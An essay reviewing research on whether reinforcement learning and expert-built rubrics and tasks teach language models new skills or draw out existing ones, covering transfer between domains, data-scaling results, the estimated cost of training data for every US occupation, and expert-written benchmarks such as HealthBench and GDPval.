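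In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models, mostly of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning (RL), using mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given enough attempts, somewhere in the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its RL version at 128 attempts.

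A model given hundreds of attempts may sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes on a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had solved 25 problems in fewer than 5 percent of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation in programming, where a solution must pass every test. But the programming and image experiments started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, so they show what RL added to earlier post-training rather than to pretraining alone.

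Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike RL, let models solve problems that their base models did not. These models had been trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. The evidence therefore supports the middle form for the RL methods of the time, but counts against it for post-training in general. An expert's demonstration can also supply steps that are unfamiliar to the model.

### The dispute over what RL adds

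One reply was that the RL runs had been too short. ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, used many more training steps and a broader range of tasks. Its main claim, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), is that prolonged RL can put some problems within reach that the base model did not solve despite extensive sampling. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says that in ProRL the range of solvable problems kept growing on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar tasks but plateaued on others.

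*MATH-Beyond* (2025) made the test harder by using mathematics problems that base models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. RL-trained models solved only a modest share of them, and distilled models did much better. The distilled models started from base models of similar size, so the base models were evidently able to learn the solutions but had difficulty finding them by trial and error.

Another reply is that a model can learn to solve new problems and still score lower at large $k$, for example by learning 10 problems and losing 12. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some that the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable, while others were no longer solved. Part of this could be luck. A problem that a model solves once in 500 attempts on average will go unsolved in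 256 attempts about 60 percent of the time, so a second batch from the unchanged model would also solve some of the "unsolvable" problems. Luck is a weaker explanation for the paper's finding that training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised the overall score at 256 attempts above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

Other experiments from 2026 support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Most of the improvement from short RL runs was in formatting, though longer training also produced a modest gain in reasoning. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the RL version solved 19. The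 team therefore cancelled a planned longer run. However, it had not tried ProRL's recipe, and 30 problems are too few for a precise estimate.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. The effect of RL depends on whether the starting model ever produces a complete solution and whether it has mastered the separate steps. If it sometimes produces a full solution, RL makes that solution more frequent. If it knows the steps but almost never puts them together, RL has too little to reward. In experiments with artificial tasks, RL improved only models that already reached some solutions, and mastering the steps was not enough by itself. Training that showed a model how to combine the steps led it to reach some solutions, and RL then produced large gains.

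This is the best account of the dispute so far. In it, experts supply demonstrations or easier intermediate tasks for problems a model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that RL on such problems needs outside structure. The middle form is therefore roughly right for ordinary RL alone, but wrong for RL that follows well-chosen demonstrations. Most of the evidence comes from small models trained on mathematics and code problems with checkable answers.

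### Rubrics from physicians and from models

Most experiments in medicine measure average scores rather than success over hundreds of attempts, but they are better at showing how much a rubric's author matters. For the main experiments in *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics, using reference answers as a guide. The simplest baseline was RL with a judge model that scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Training with rubrics beat this baseline by up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, so the differences in points are smaller. A baseline whose judge could see the reference answer came much closer to the results of training with rubrics.

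A smaller experiment compared human and model authors directly. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge's score without a reference answer | 23.9% |
| RL, judge's score with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, model-written rubrics without a reference answer | 32.0% |
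| RL, human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| RL, model-written rubrics with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics did slightly better than the human-written ones when the model could see a reference answer. In a separate comparison, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without a reference answer led to a score of 34.2 percent, almost the same as human-written rubrics. Differences of about a point on 1,000 prompts are too small to rank the methods, but the results suggest that a lab could buy reference answers and have a model write the rubrics, or even do without the answers with only a small drop in score. Gunjal and colleagues work at the vendor Scale AI, so they had no commercial reason to find that human rubrics were replaceable.

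In a larger comparison, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (*ClinAlign*, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with several sets of rubrics for 7,034 medical questions that people had asked chatbots. GPT-5.1 drafted one set, and physicians revised it. The researchers and physicians then condensed recurring patterns into 119 principles, such as explaining the limits of advice given without an examination. A model used these principles to write new rubrics for each question.

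| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench overall | Medical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.1 drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 |
| Physician-revised drafts | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 |
| Rubrics from principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 |
| Rubrics from principles, 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 |

GPT-5.1's draft rubrics produced 90 percent of the gain that physician-revised rubrics achieved on the hard questions, but only 61 percent overall and none on medical reasoning, tested on a separate benchmark. The physicians' revisions therefore added something, most clearly on medical reasoning, which is the hardest of the three measures to fake. The drafts also drew on physicians' expertise, because GPT-5.1 wrote them after seeing which of two answers a majority of three physicians preferred. Drafts written without those preferences might have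 done worse.

Lyu and colleagues paid the physicians $24 an hour for 632 hours of work, which came to $15,173, or about $2.16 a question. At the $160 to $185 an hour that Mercor offered general practitioners in Ireland, the same hours would have cost between about $101,000 and $117,000. The work averaged a little over five minutes per question, shared between at least two physicians. The comparison is thus between a model's draft and a lightly edited draft, and a rubric that a specialist spends an hour writing might be better. The principles also saved physicians' time, because physicians approved them once and a model could then apply them to thousands of questions that no physician had seen.

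These experiments mostly support the middle form. The small model learned from its own answers, and the rubrics only ranked them. Its scores usually stopped rising within 20 updates, which would be surprising if it were learning medicine from scratch. The strong form also has some support. When Lyu and colleagues gave models the relevant principles and rubrics as they answered and let them revise, scores on the hard questions rose without any training. This benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

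Imitation worked badly in both studies. In a pilot, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model on 9,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written to satisfy physicians' rubrics. The model's scores on the training questions rose from 41 to about 52 percent, but its scores on new questions showed no lasting improvement. So *LIMA*'s idea that a model needs only a small set of good answers does not hold for clinical advice, at least for a small model and this kind of fine-tuning.

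*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that models write good rubrics. Judges chose the better of two answers, and were about 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. Generating more model-written rubrics helped little. The models tended to miss unstated requirements, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose misleading pairs, such as ones in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. A model in training also produces many pairs that are easy to rank, so a rubric that fails on the difficult pairs can still improve the model. The gap may matter more late in training, when the model no longer makes easy mistakes. *RubricBench* tests only judging, so it is not direct evidence for or against any form of pretraining sufficiency.

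In law, *LexReward* (2026) shows that the gains from training depend on which parts of an answer the grader checks. RL with a reward model built on a taxonomy of legal answers raised the average of five measures of legal content by 6.04 points over supervised fine-tuning. A reward based on shared wording improved the final answer but left supporting parts, such as the legal basis, unchanged or worse. This is evidence that post-training changes more than format, but it cannot show whether the base model already had the legal skill.

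Some developers already use models to write professional training tasks. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA had a model write analyst-style questions from the public filings of S&P 500 companies and checked them with repeated answers and voting. *Autodata* (2026) describes a system that writes legal questions and rubrics for training a small model. The system sends back any question on which the small model's attempts all score about the same, a pass-rate check much like the one human task builders perform.

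### How gains grow with more tasks

If a model already has a skill, a few examples should bring most of it out, whereas a model that lacks the skill should keep improving as it sees more examples. The way performance changes with the number of examples is therefore useful evidence of whether the model already had the skill. It is not conclusive, because one example can teach a simple rule that was missing, and a latent skill can take many attempts to become reliable.

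Surge AI has published results that fit elicitation. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 900 tasks, mostly business writing and scheduling, with rubrics written by experts. The average share of criteria it met on new tasks rose from 57.9 to 73.4 percent. A Qwen model about 60 times as large scored 73.9 percent without this training. The result fits both the middle and the weak forms, because a small amount of data was enough and a larger general model did about as well without it. However, the tasks typically had 19 criteria each, so experts made some 17,000 separate judgements. The result also comes from a single training run, with no comparison to model-written rubrics.

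Mercor has run similar experiments with tasks in investment banking, consulting and law. Its test, *APEX-Agents* (2026), contains 480 tasks set in 33 simulated projects. In January, Mercor (2026) reported that RL on 874 expert tasks nearly doubled an open model's score from 3.8 percent, with the largest gains in corporate law. In February, Mercor (2026) trained a 355-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 tasks, and it ranked first in corporate law and fourth overall. Before training, the model had often given up after briefly stating that it could not find the right files, so part of what it learned was to keep looking. By September, Mercor (2026) had reproduced the gains with public training software and a 397-billion-parameter model.

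Training on hundreds of examples doubled the score, but the score started very low, so most tasks remained unsolved. Mercor takes this as proof that hundreds of examples are enough. The model also changed between January and February, so it is impossible to say what the extra thousand tasks contributed.

In studies that varied only the amount of data, scores rose quickly at first and then slowly. Lyu and colleagues trained on between 1,000 and 20,000 medical questions, keeping total computing the same. Scores improved at every step, but most between 1,000 and 5,000 questions. *WorkFactory* (2026), which turns descriptions of professional work into tasks for an agent, trained on up to 110,000 tasks. A 35-billion-parameter model gained 686 points on an Elo scale of office work, 447 of them from the first 5,000 tasks and only 13 from the last 35,000. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of 447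 points means winning about 93 percent of comparisons, and a lead of 13 means winning 52 percent. The early jump fits elicitation of skills the model already had, while the gains between 5,000 and 75,000 tasks, about a third of the total, look more like additional skill or reliability.

Variety may matter more than volume. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted the curve

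$$L=KD^{-\alpha}+L_\infty$$

where $L$ is the model's remaining error, $D$ is the amount of data and $L_\infty$ is the error that more data cannot remove. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.41 for the number of environments, 0.26 for the number of tasks and 0.11 for the number of attempts. At those rates, halving the removable error takes about 5 times as many environments, 14 times as many tasks or 545 times as many attempts. With few environments, adding tasks brought almost no benefit. The exponents come from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics and code, so they may differ for office work. But they give labs a reason to buy many kinds of simulated workplace, even if their models need only a little data from each.

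*NexForge* (2026) generated 2,000 office tasks automatically instead of having experts write them. Training on these tasks raised a 35-billion-parameter model from 813 to 1,338 on an Elo scale, about level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. To move from command-line work to office work, the developers changed only the specification of the tasks. This supports the weak form, because the model needed little new data for a new field. However, the model started as a base model, so some of the gain must have come from learning to act as an assistant.

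Some projects use a lot of data. *MedPsy* (2026) describes small medical models whose developers generated about 10 million rows of training material, using a 235-billion-parameter medical model to write the long answers. Many of those rows may be redundant, but the figure is a reason not to treat a quick early gain as a measure of everything a field requires.

### Changes in how the model works

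In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) started with an open 120-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA had already post-trained and ran RL separately on five of Surge AI's expert-built datasets. Across 12 benchmarks, the gains ranged from 4.5 to 13.8 points. Because scores alone do not show what a model learned, they also compared its attempts before and after training.

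One test task was to send account statements to clients who owed money, following the company's standard policy. The original model looked for the policy in the wrong place, never opened the inbox, and sent two statements based on assumed standard practice. An email in the inbox set a minimum balance for statements, and one of the two clients owed less than that. The trained model read the email first and sent only the correct statement. After training, the share of tasks on this benchmark in which the model never opened the inbox or the company chat fell from 74 to 41 percent. The likely cause is the training rubrics, which reduce the reward to zero or below if the model changes something it should have left alone.

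The chart results are similar. The trained model's accuracy on professional charts rose from 39.4 to 50.6 percent with tools for running code and enlarging images, but by only 0.2 points without them. RL had taught the model to measure a chart instead of estimating its values, but apparently had not improved its visual perception.

The original model could already read an email and write code to measure a bar, so these findings fit the middle form well. Whether they weaken the strong form depends on how much a better prompt would have improved the original model. Mehta and Chen came close to testing this on questions about documents. They gave the original and trained models a system prompt like the one used in training, and the trained model stayed 5.0 points ahead. When they also asked both models to check their work, the lead was 3.8 points, with an error range that just included zero.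 They did not test a prompt that told the model to read the inbox before acting. The trained models also wrote more on most benchmarks, using up to about twice as many tokens per attempt, which could account for part of the improvement.

It is hard to know how much of this required expertise without a comparison set written by models or non-experts. It may take a banker to invent a realistic policy and hide it in a plausible inbox. But the model learns from the task to look for the rules before acting, and any careful office worker could teach that.

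### Small models as stand-ins

Most of these experiments used models far weaker than the ones labs buy expert data for, and a weak model has more to gain from simple corrections. With the same expanded set of rubrics, Lyu and colleagues raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the hard medical questions by 22.0 points and a 30-billion-parameter model's score by 18.4. That difference is modest, and the benefit does not have to vanish as models improve. Mehta and Chen's coding run raised the score on one benchmark from 86.9 to 92.1 percent, which removed about 40 percent of the failures.

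The comparison between expert-written and model-written data is harder to extend to frontier models. The developer of a small model can use a much stronger model to write rubrics and answers, as Lyu and colleagues did with GPT-5.1. A leading lab has no stronger model to use, so it may depend more on people for knowledge its own model lacks. Still, writing a good task can be easier than solving it, especially when the writer starts from a document that contains the answer. A lab could have its best model write tasks from such documents and reserve its experts for cases where the model's rubrics miss something.

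Scores on Mercor's *APEX-Agents* test show how far small experiments are from the frontier. When the test came out, the best models passed 23 to 27 percent of tasks in each of its three professions. On a later Mercor leaderboard, Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 percent. Better pretraining, general RL and purchased professional tasks could all have contributed to that rise. The models' developers, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are both Mercor customers.

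## Tests of transfer between domains

Most experiments with expert data have tested a model on tasks similar to its training tasks. A lab that wants a model to handle every kind of office work also needs to know whether training transfers, meaning that it improves the model on tasks outside the training data. If learning to reconcile accounts also makes a model better at processing insurance claims, the lab can buy data for a few well-chosen jobs instead of for every occupation.

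In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy, asked where beyond mathematics and coding a computer can grade answers to hard problems, and how far gains in those areas spill over into other tasks. She thought AI could keep advancing rapidly only if developers got a good answer to at least one of these questions.

A task can have a definite answer and still be hard to grade. For example, someone has to run an experiment to find out whether a chemical synthesis works. In contrast, a program can easily check whether a poem meets set constraints, even though there is no single right answer. Developers have since used rubrics to extend automatic grading to law and medicine, but Toner pointed out that a grader model may reward something other than what experts care about.

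Toner guessed that automatic grading would work for only a small part of what people want from AI, and that spillover would let models learn much of the rest from hand-made datasets of perhaps hundreds or thousands of examples each. Surge's and Mercor's results with about 1,000 tasks fit that guess about dataset size. Toner was unsure how much each dataset would cover. One might be enough for a whole personal assistant, or developers might need separate ones for booking flights and scheduling meetings.

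Spillover seems to be stronger from open-ended tasks to mathematics and coding than in the other direction. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), RL on open-ended chat prompts, with a reward model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as RL on mathematics problems did. An automatic answer checker brought only limited gains on open-ended tasks, whatever the training prompts. The reward model brought larger gains, which grew as the prompts became more open-ended. These experiments covered single answers rather than long tasks, but they suggest that a lab can't rely on cheap mathematics problems to improve a model's office work.

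### Imitation and changed rules

How a model is trained affects whether its skills transfer to a slightly different task. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game and a navigation task. In the game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and was then tested on using "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rule.

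| Test under the new rule | Before | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation steps, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation steps, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Imitation made the model worse at every version of the new task. The near-zero navigation scores probably mean that the model kept giving compass directions regardless of the prompt. RL helped every time, but the model was still far from mastering arithmetic, since it won only 15 percent of card games. RL also depended on some prior imitation to stabilize the format of the answers.

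Changing a king's value from 10 to 13 in a card game is similar to changing a shop's refund period from 30 days to 14. Training on one firm's demonstrations could therefore make a model worse at following another firm's rules. This damage may be avoidable, since *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the difference in generalization to the data each method trains on and tries to close the gap by filtering the training examples.

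### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer between less similar domains. They trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on mathematics alone, one to imitate a larger model's correct solutions and another through RL with a reward for the right answer.

| Test | Base model | After imitation | After RL |
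|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

RL on mathematics added 15 points in science and 11 in coding, but fewer than 3 on medical questions, a tenth of the gain in mathematics. The small medical gain makes sense if medicine depends more on facts that mathematics problems don't contain. Planning scores rose so much, and by such similar amounts with both methods, that the base model may have been failing for a simple reason, such as not giving its answer in the expected form.

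Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published reasoning models. Most of those that did well in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other areas. Gains transferred better in models trained with RL than in those trained by imitation, across model sizes and families.

This partly agrees with what people in the industry told Barber and Denain. A founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other capabilities, and another interviewee thought that demand for them might be shrinking. Their customers increasingly want models to use business software, which has less in common with algebra than a science exam does.

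AI's record at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, also suggests limited transfer. In 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold there would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson predicted that it would be one more benchmark. Patel recalled the exchange in *Grant Sanderson*, a 2026 episode of his podcast, and now thinks Sanderson was right.

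*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) found that the domain a model trained on made a large difference to its performance in other domains. Many training schedules favour the domain the model is currently learning fastest, even though learning it may not help in any other. The paper proposes checking whether a weight update from one domain points in a direction that would also improve performance in the others. A lab could use a similar check to decide which expert data to buy more of.

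### From one simulated world to another

Transfer between environments can be very weak. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in one of five environments: an online shop, a question-answering task with a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. They then tested each model in the other four.

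The smaller model gained an average of 50.7 points in the environment it had trained in and 3.3 points in the others. The larger model's average gains were 41.5 and 3.4 points. Gains in the other environments were thus only 7 or 8 percent as large as those in the training environment.

The results behind those averages vary widely. Training with the search engine raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score in the online shop from 28.6 to 47.1, because both tasks reward precise search queries. Training in the grid world cut the shop score to 10.3, because the model had come to depend on the list of available actions that the grid world provides at every step.

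Transfer was often negative in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a Meta-led study by Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) that trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four environments. In the runs that started from a model with some practice in three of the four, all 12 scores in other environments fell. Part of the drop must be forgetting, since the model already had skills to lose. Xi and colleagues saw small gains instead, perhaps because they started from general-purpose models without this practice.

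Both studies also tested ways to limit the damage. Xi and colleagues trained a model in the online shop and then in the crafting game, and its shop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. A model trained in five environments in sequence did about as well as one trained in all five together. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details to what the model saw, such as the colour of a wall. After training in the online shop with these distractions, the model scored 25.8 percent in the household environment, compared with 17.0 after training without them and 21.9 before RL. The distractions also raised its scores in the other two environments, but not to their levels before RL.

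Surge AI reports much better transfer from training in a simulated company. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online retailer of computer parts, with more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products, and 23 tools for working with them. Experts wrote the customer-support tasks and rubrics. The team trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, with RL on 1,000 tasks, then tested it on 150 others and on outside benchmarks.

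| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks at the same retailer | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| Retail customer service (τ²-Bench) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Calling several tools at once (BFCL Parallel) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Long tasks in 32 applications (Toolathlon) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The last row is the most interesting because Toolathlon includes jobs such as grading coursework and managing cloud software. The gain there was 60 percent as large as the gain at the retailer. After training, the model solved 19 of the 108 Toolathlon tasks in all three runs, up from 10. It also took 33 steps per task instead of 28, which suggests it had learned to look further before answering.

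Surge sells environments like this one, and it tested only one model. Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer partly to realistic workflows and expert rubrics, but they did not train a comparison model on simpler or machine-written tasks. Liu and colleagues found that realism was not the main factor. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, preserved other skills better than training on the realistic household did. They found that transfer was better when the environment showed the model a lot of information and required long plans. The Surge retailer has both features, so they might explain the transfer just as well as realism does. Liu and colleagues tested only four environments and call their evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

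*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) also suggests that experts may not be essential. DeepSeek had an AI agent build 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks. In one task, the model must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a hotel or restaurant, on a food budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. A program can check a plan far more easily than a model can find one. RL on these tasks alone substantially improved the model's scores on tool-use benchmarks it had not trained on.

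### More environments or better-chosen ones

If a single environment teaches habits that fail elsewhere, more variety should help. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 small environments by hand, including sorting, Sudoku and integration. They trained each of four models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of these environments, then tested them on 50 others. Every model did better on those 50 as the number of training environments rose. Each environment can generate unlimited problems, so the improvement must have come from the variety of environments rather than the number of problems.

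Zeng and colleagues then took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original 136,000 problems and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score on six outside tests of mathematics, coding and logic rose by 3.4 points. Continuing with the old problems added 0.5 points, despite using more than three times as much computing. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) similarly found that an 8-billion-parameter model improved more at mathematics after training on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments than after training on 25,000 real coding problems.

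Training on a greater variety of environments can also hurt performance. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered 200 environments that show the model images. With total computing fixed, scores rose and fell as they added more types of environment. One model trained on a mixture did 10.7 percent worse than separate models trained on each environment, but only 1.3 percent worse when text replaced the images, so the logic of the tasks was not the main cause. The images made updates from different environments more likely to pull the weights in opposite directions.

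They then broke the models' attempts into steps, such as finding a target's position, and identified 72 core abilities across the 200 environments. An algorithm picked environments one at a time, favouring those that added new abilities and avoiding those that repeated or conflicted with earlier choices. It covered all 72 abilities with only 30 environments, and training on those 30 worked better than training on all 200. With a fixed amount of computing, a smaller set also allows more practice on each environment, which could explain part of the advantage.

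It is unclear whether transfer improves with model size. Xi and colleagues found almost the same average at 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the asymmetry in *Where and What to Reward?* held across sizes. Surge and DeepSeek got better results with much larger models, but they also used different tasks and tests.

### Tasks that a model cannot replay

Toner's question about automatic grading may leave out a second requirement. In the conversation with Sanderson, Patel argued that fast progress in mathematics depends on "grindability" as well as on checkable answers. He uses the word for repeated practice from the same starting point, which labs make possible by buying copies of websites. When a model works on hundreds of copies of a frozen code repository, any difference in the results comes from what the model did, because everything else is identical.

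Running a business or trading shares for a day also has a clear measure of success, but the market changes from day to day. A trader who does better on Tuesday than on Monday may have made better decisions or had an easier day, and comparing the two attempts can't show which.

Sanderson agreed that formal checking matters less than people assume. Google DeepMind's first strong Olympiad system wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, but a year later the company used ordinary language for the proofs. Still, he thought nobody had fully used one advantage of Lean. A program could keep extending a library of verified proofs for ten years without a person checking on it, and Sanderson could think of no other field where that was possible.

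Patel replied that models can also check work in ordinary language. DeepSeek trained one model to check mathematical proofs and another to check the first model's assessments. Patel suspected labs use model judges similarly to teach cleaner coding. Sanderson doubted this would work as well for writing. A model can tell a B essay from an A essay, but it may not be able to tell an A essay from one that people would actually want to read.

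Some work takes too long to judge for any of these methods to be useful. Academicians rejected Évariste Galois's papers on the ideas that became group theory, and mathematicians took about a century to see their full value. An environment that rewarded quick approval would have trained a model to abandon those ideas.

Patel calls his theory "totally naive" because he doesn't know what labs do internally. Even if he is right, a model might learn judgement from tasks it can replay and then apply it to tasks it can't. The experiments above provide no evidence on this, because they all measured transfer to tests that a computer can reset and grade.

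### The cost of covering every occupation

O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, divides the workforce into 923 occupations and their work into 18,797 tasks. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses the list to find out which jobs AI benchmarks cover, but it can also be the basis for a rough estimate of what it would cost to buy training data for all of them. If $N$ is the number of O*NET tasks, $k$ the number of training problems for each and $p$ the price of a problem, the cost is

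$$C=Nkp$$

At $1,000 per problem, the total is about $1.9 billion for 100 problems per task and about $19 billion for 1,000. The larger figure is as much as OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026.

Only the number of O*NET tasks comes from data. The price is an assumption within the range labs usually pay, and the numbers of problems are guesses. A thousand problems may be generous, since Surge used that many for the whole job of customer support. But the estimate leaves out the software. Ten copies of complex programs for every occupation, at $300,000 each, would add $2.8 billion, though many occupations could share them.

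Each row of the next table changes one assumption in the larger estimate.

| Change | Assumption | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Weak transfer | Saves 7% of the problems | $17.5 billion |
| Strong transfer | Saves 60% of the problems | $7.5 billion |
| Overlapping skills | 15% of tasks cover the skills in the rest | $2.8 billion |
| Exclusive rights | Every problem costs 4 to 5 times as much | $75 to $94 billion |
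| Upkeep | Half the problems need replacing each year for five years | $66 billion |
| Firm-specific work | 1,000 firms each need 10 extra problems for 2,000 tasks | $39 billion |

The 7 percent comes from Xi and colleagues' smaller model, the 60 percent from Surge's Toolathlon result and the 15 percent from Zhu and colleagues' selection of 30 environments out of 200. None of these studies measured how much transfer would reduce the amount of data needed, so the first three totals are only illustrations.

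Transfer might save less than the table implies if it replaces only the gains that take the fewest tasks. In *WorkFactory*, the first 5,000 of 110,000 tasks produced two thirds of the improvement. If transfer from other work had already supplied that much, a developer satisfied with it would have needed none of the tasks, but one who wanted the full improvement would still have needed more than 95 percent of them.

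The increases are uncertain too. A lab would probably pay for exclusive rights only where it wanted an advantage over rivals. Upkeep is needed because the problems become too easy for newer models, but by then a lab's own model might be able to write harder versions cheaply.

How well models do firm-specific work depends on how well they handle new rules. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks under fixed rules from building worlds with different rules, and argues that agents' performance often collapses when the rules change. If so, training a model on more problems about one shop's refunds won't prepare it for a shop with different rules. But the RL-trained card-playing model did slightly better under a rule it had only read in the prompt. If large models can do the same with a company handbook, most firms would need few training problems of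 their own.

Because these uncertainties multiply, the possible totals vary widely. With 100 problems per task and strong transfer, the total would be $0.75 billion. With 1,000 problems per task, exclusive rights at four times the price and five years of upkeep, it would be $263 billion, or about $53 billion a year. The large data vendors together take in a little under $6 billion a year, so the industry could pay the basic $19 billion over several years. Cost alone therefore doesn't rule out the pipeline hypothesis.

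The estimate also assigns the same price to tasks that differ greatly in how hard they are to simulate. O*NET's list of tasks for lawyers includes drafting wills and leases, which experts can easily turn into problems with rubrics. It also includes supervising legal assistants and presenting evidence in court. To train a model for a trial, a lab would need a simulated judge and jury that reacted as real ones do.

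## Expert-written tests compared with whole jobs

Experts also write the tasks that developers use to measure models. These resemble the tasks that labs buy for training. Each has a request, often some files, and either a rubric or a professional's own work to compare against. Models now do well on many of these tasks but worse on complete freelance projects, and Epoch AI found no model that could meet its standards for its own employees' work.

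### How experts turn their work into tests

Of the tests discussed here, HealthBench (2025) has the largest set of expert rubrics. According to *Medmarks* (2026), which collects medical benchmarks, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten for each. A language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed. One subset of 3,671 conversations uses 34 standard criteria, checked by several physicians, for critical behaviour such as referring an emergency. Another subset has 1,000 hard conversations, on which the leading models of the time scored below 32 percent.

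OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers many more kinds of work. It includes 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 percent of US GDP, chosen because people do them mostly on a computer and they account for the most pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a customer's quote from a price list, following international health standards.

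Other professionals in the same occupation compared the model's work with a human expert's, without labels showing which was which, instead of applying a rubric. They did this for 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public, and each comparison took more than an hour. The comparisons were not fully blind, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work was at least as good as the expert's. Ties count as successes, so two equally good workers would each score above 50 percent. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 percent of comparisons and tied 14 percent, for a score of 74 percent. The human experts scored 40 percent by the same rule.

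Mercor's *APEX-Agents* places its banking, consulting and law tasks in a messier setting. Teams of professionals each spent 5 to 10 days acting out a project, with one member playing the customer, and left behind an average of 166 files. They then wrote tasks for a model to complete using those files. One task is to value a company's payments to shareholders if it became a property investment trust, using a folder that also contains documents about unrelated companies. The rubrics average only four criteria, but a model must meet all of them to pass.

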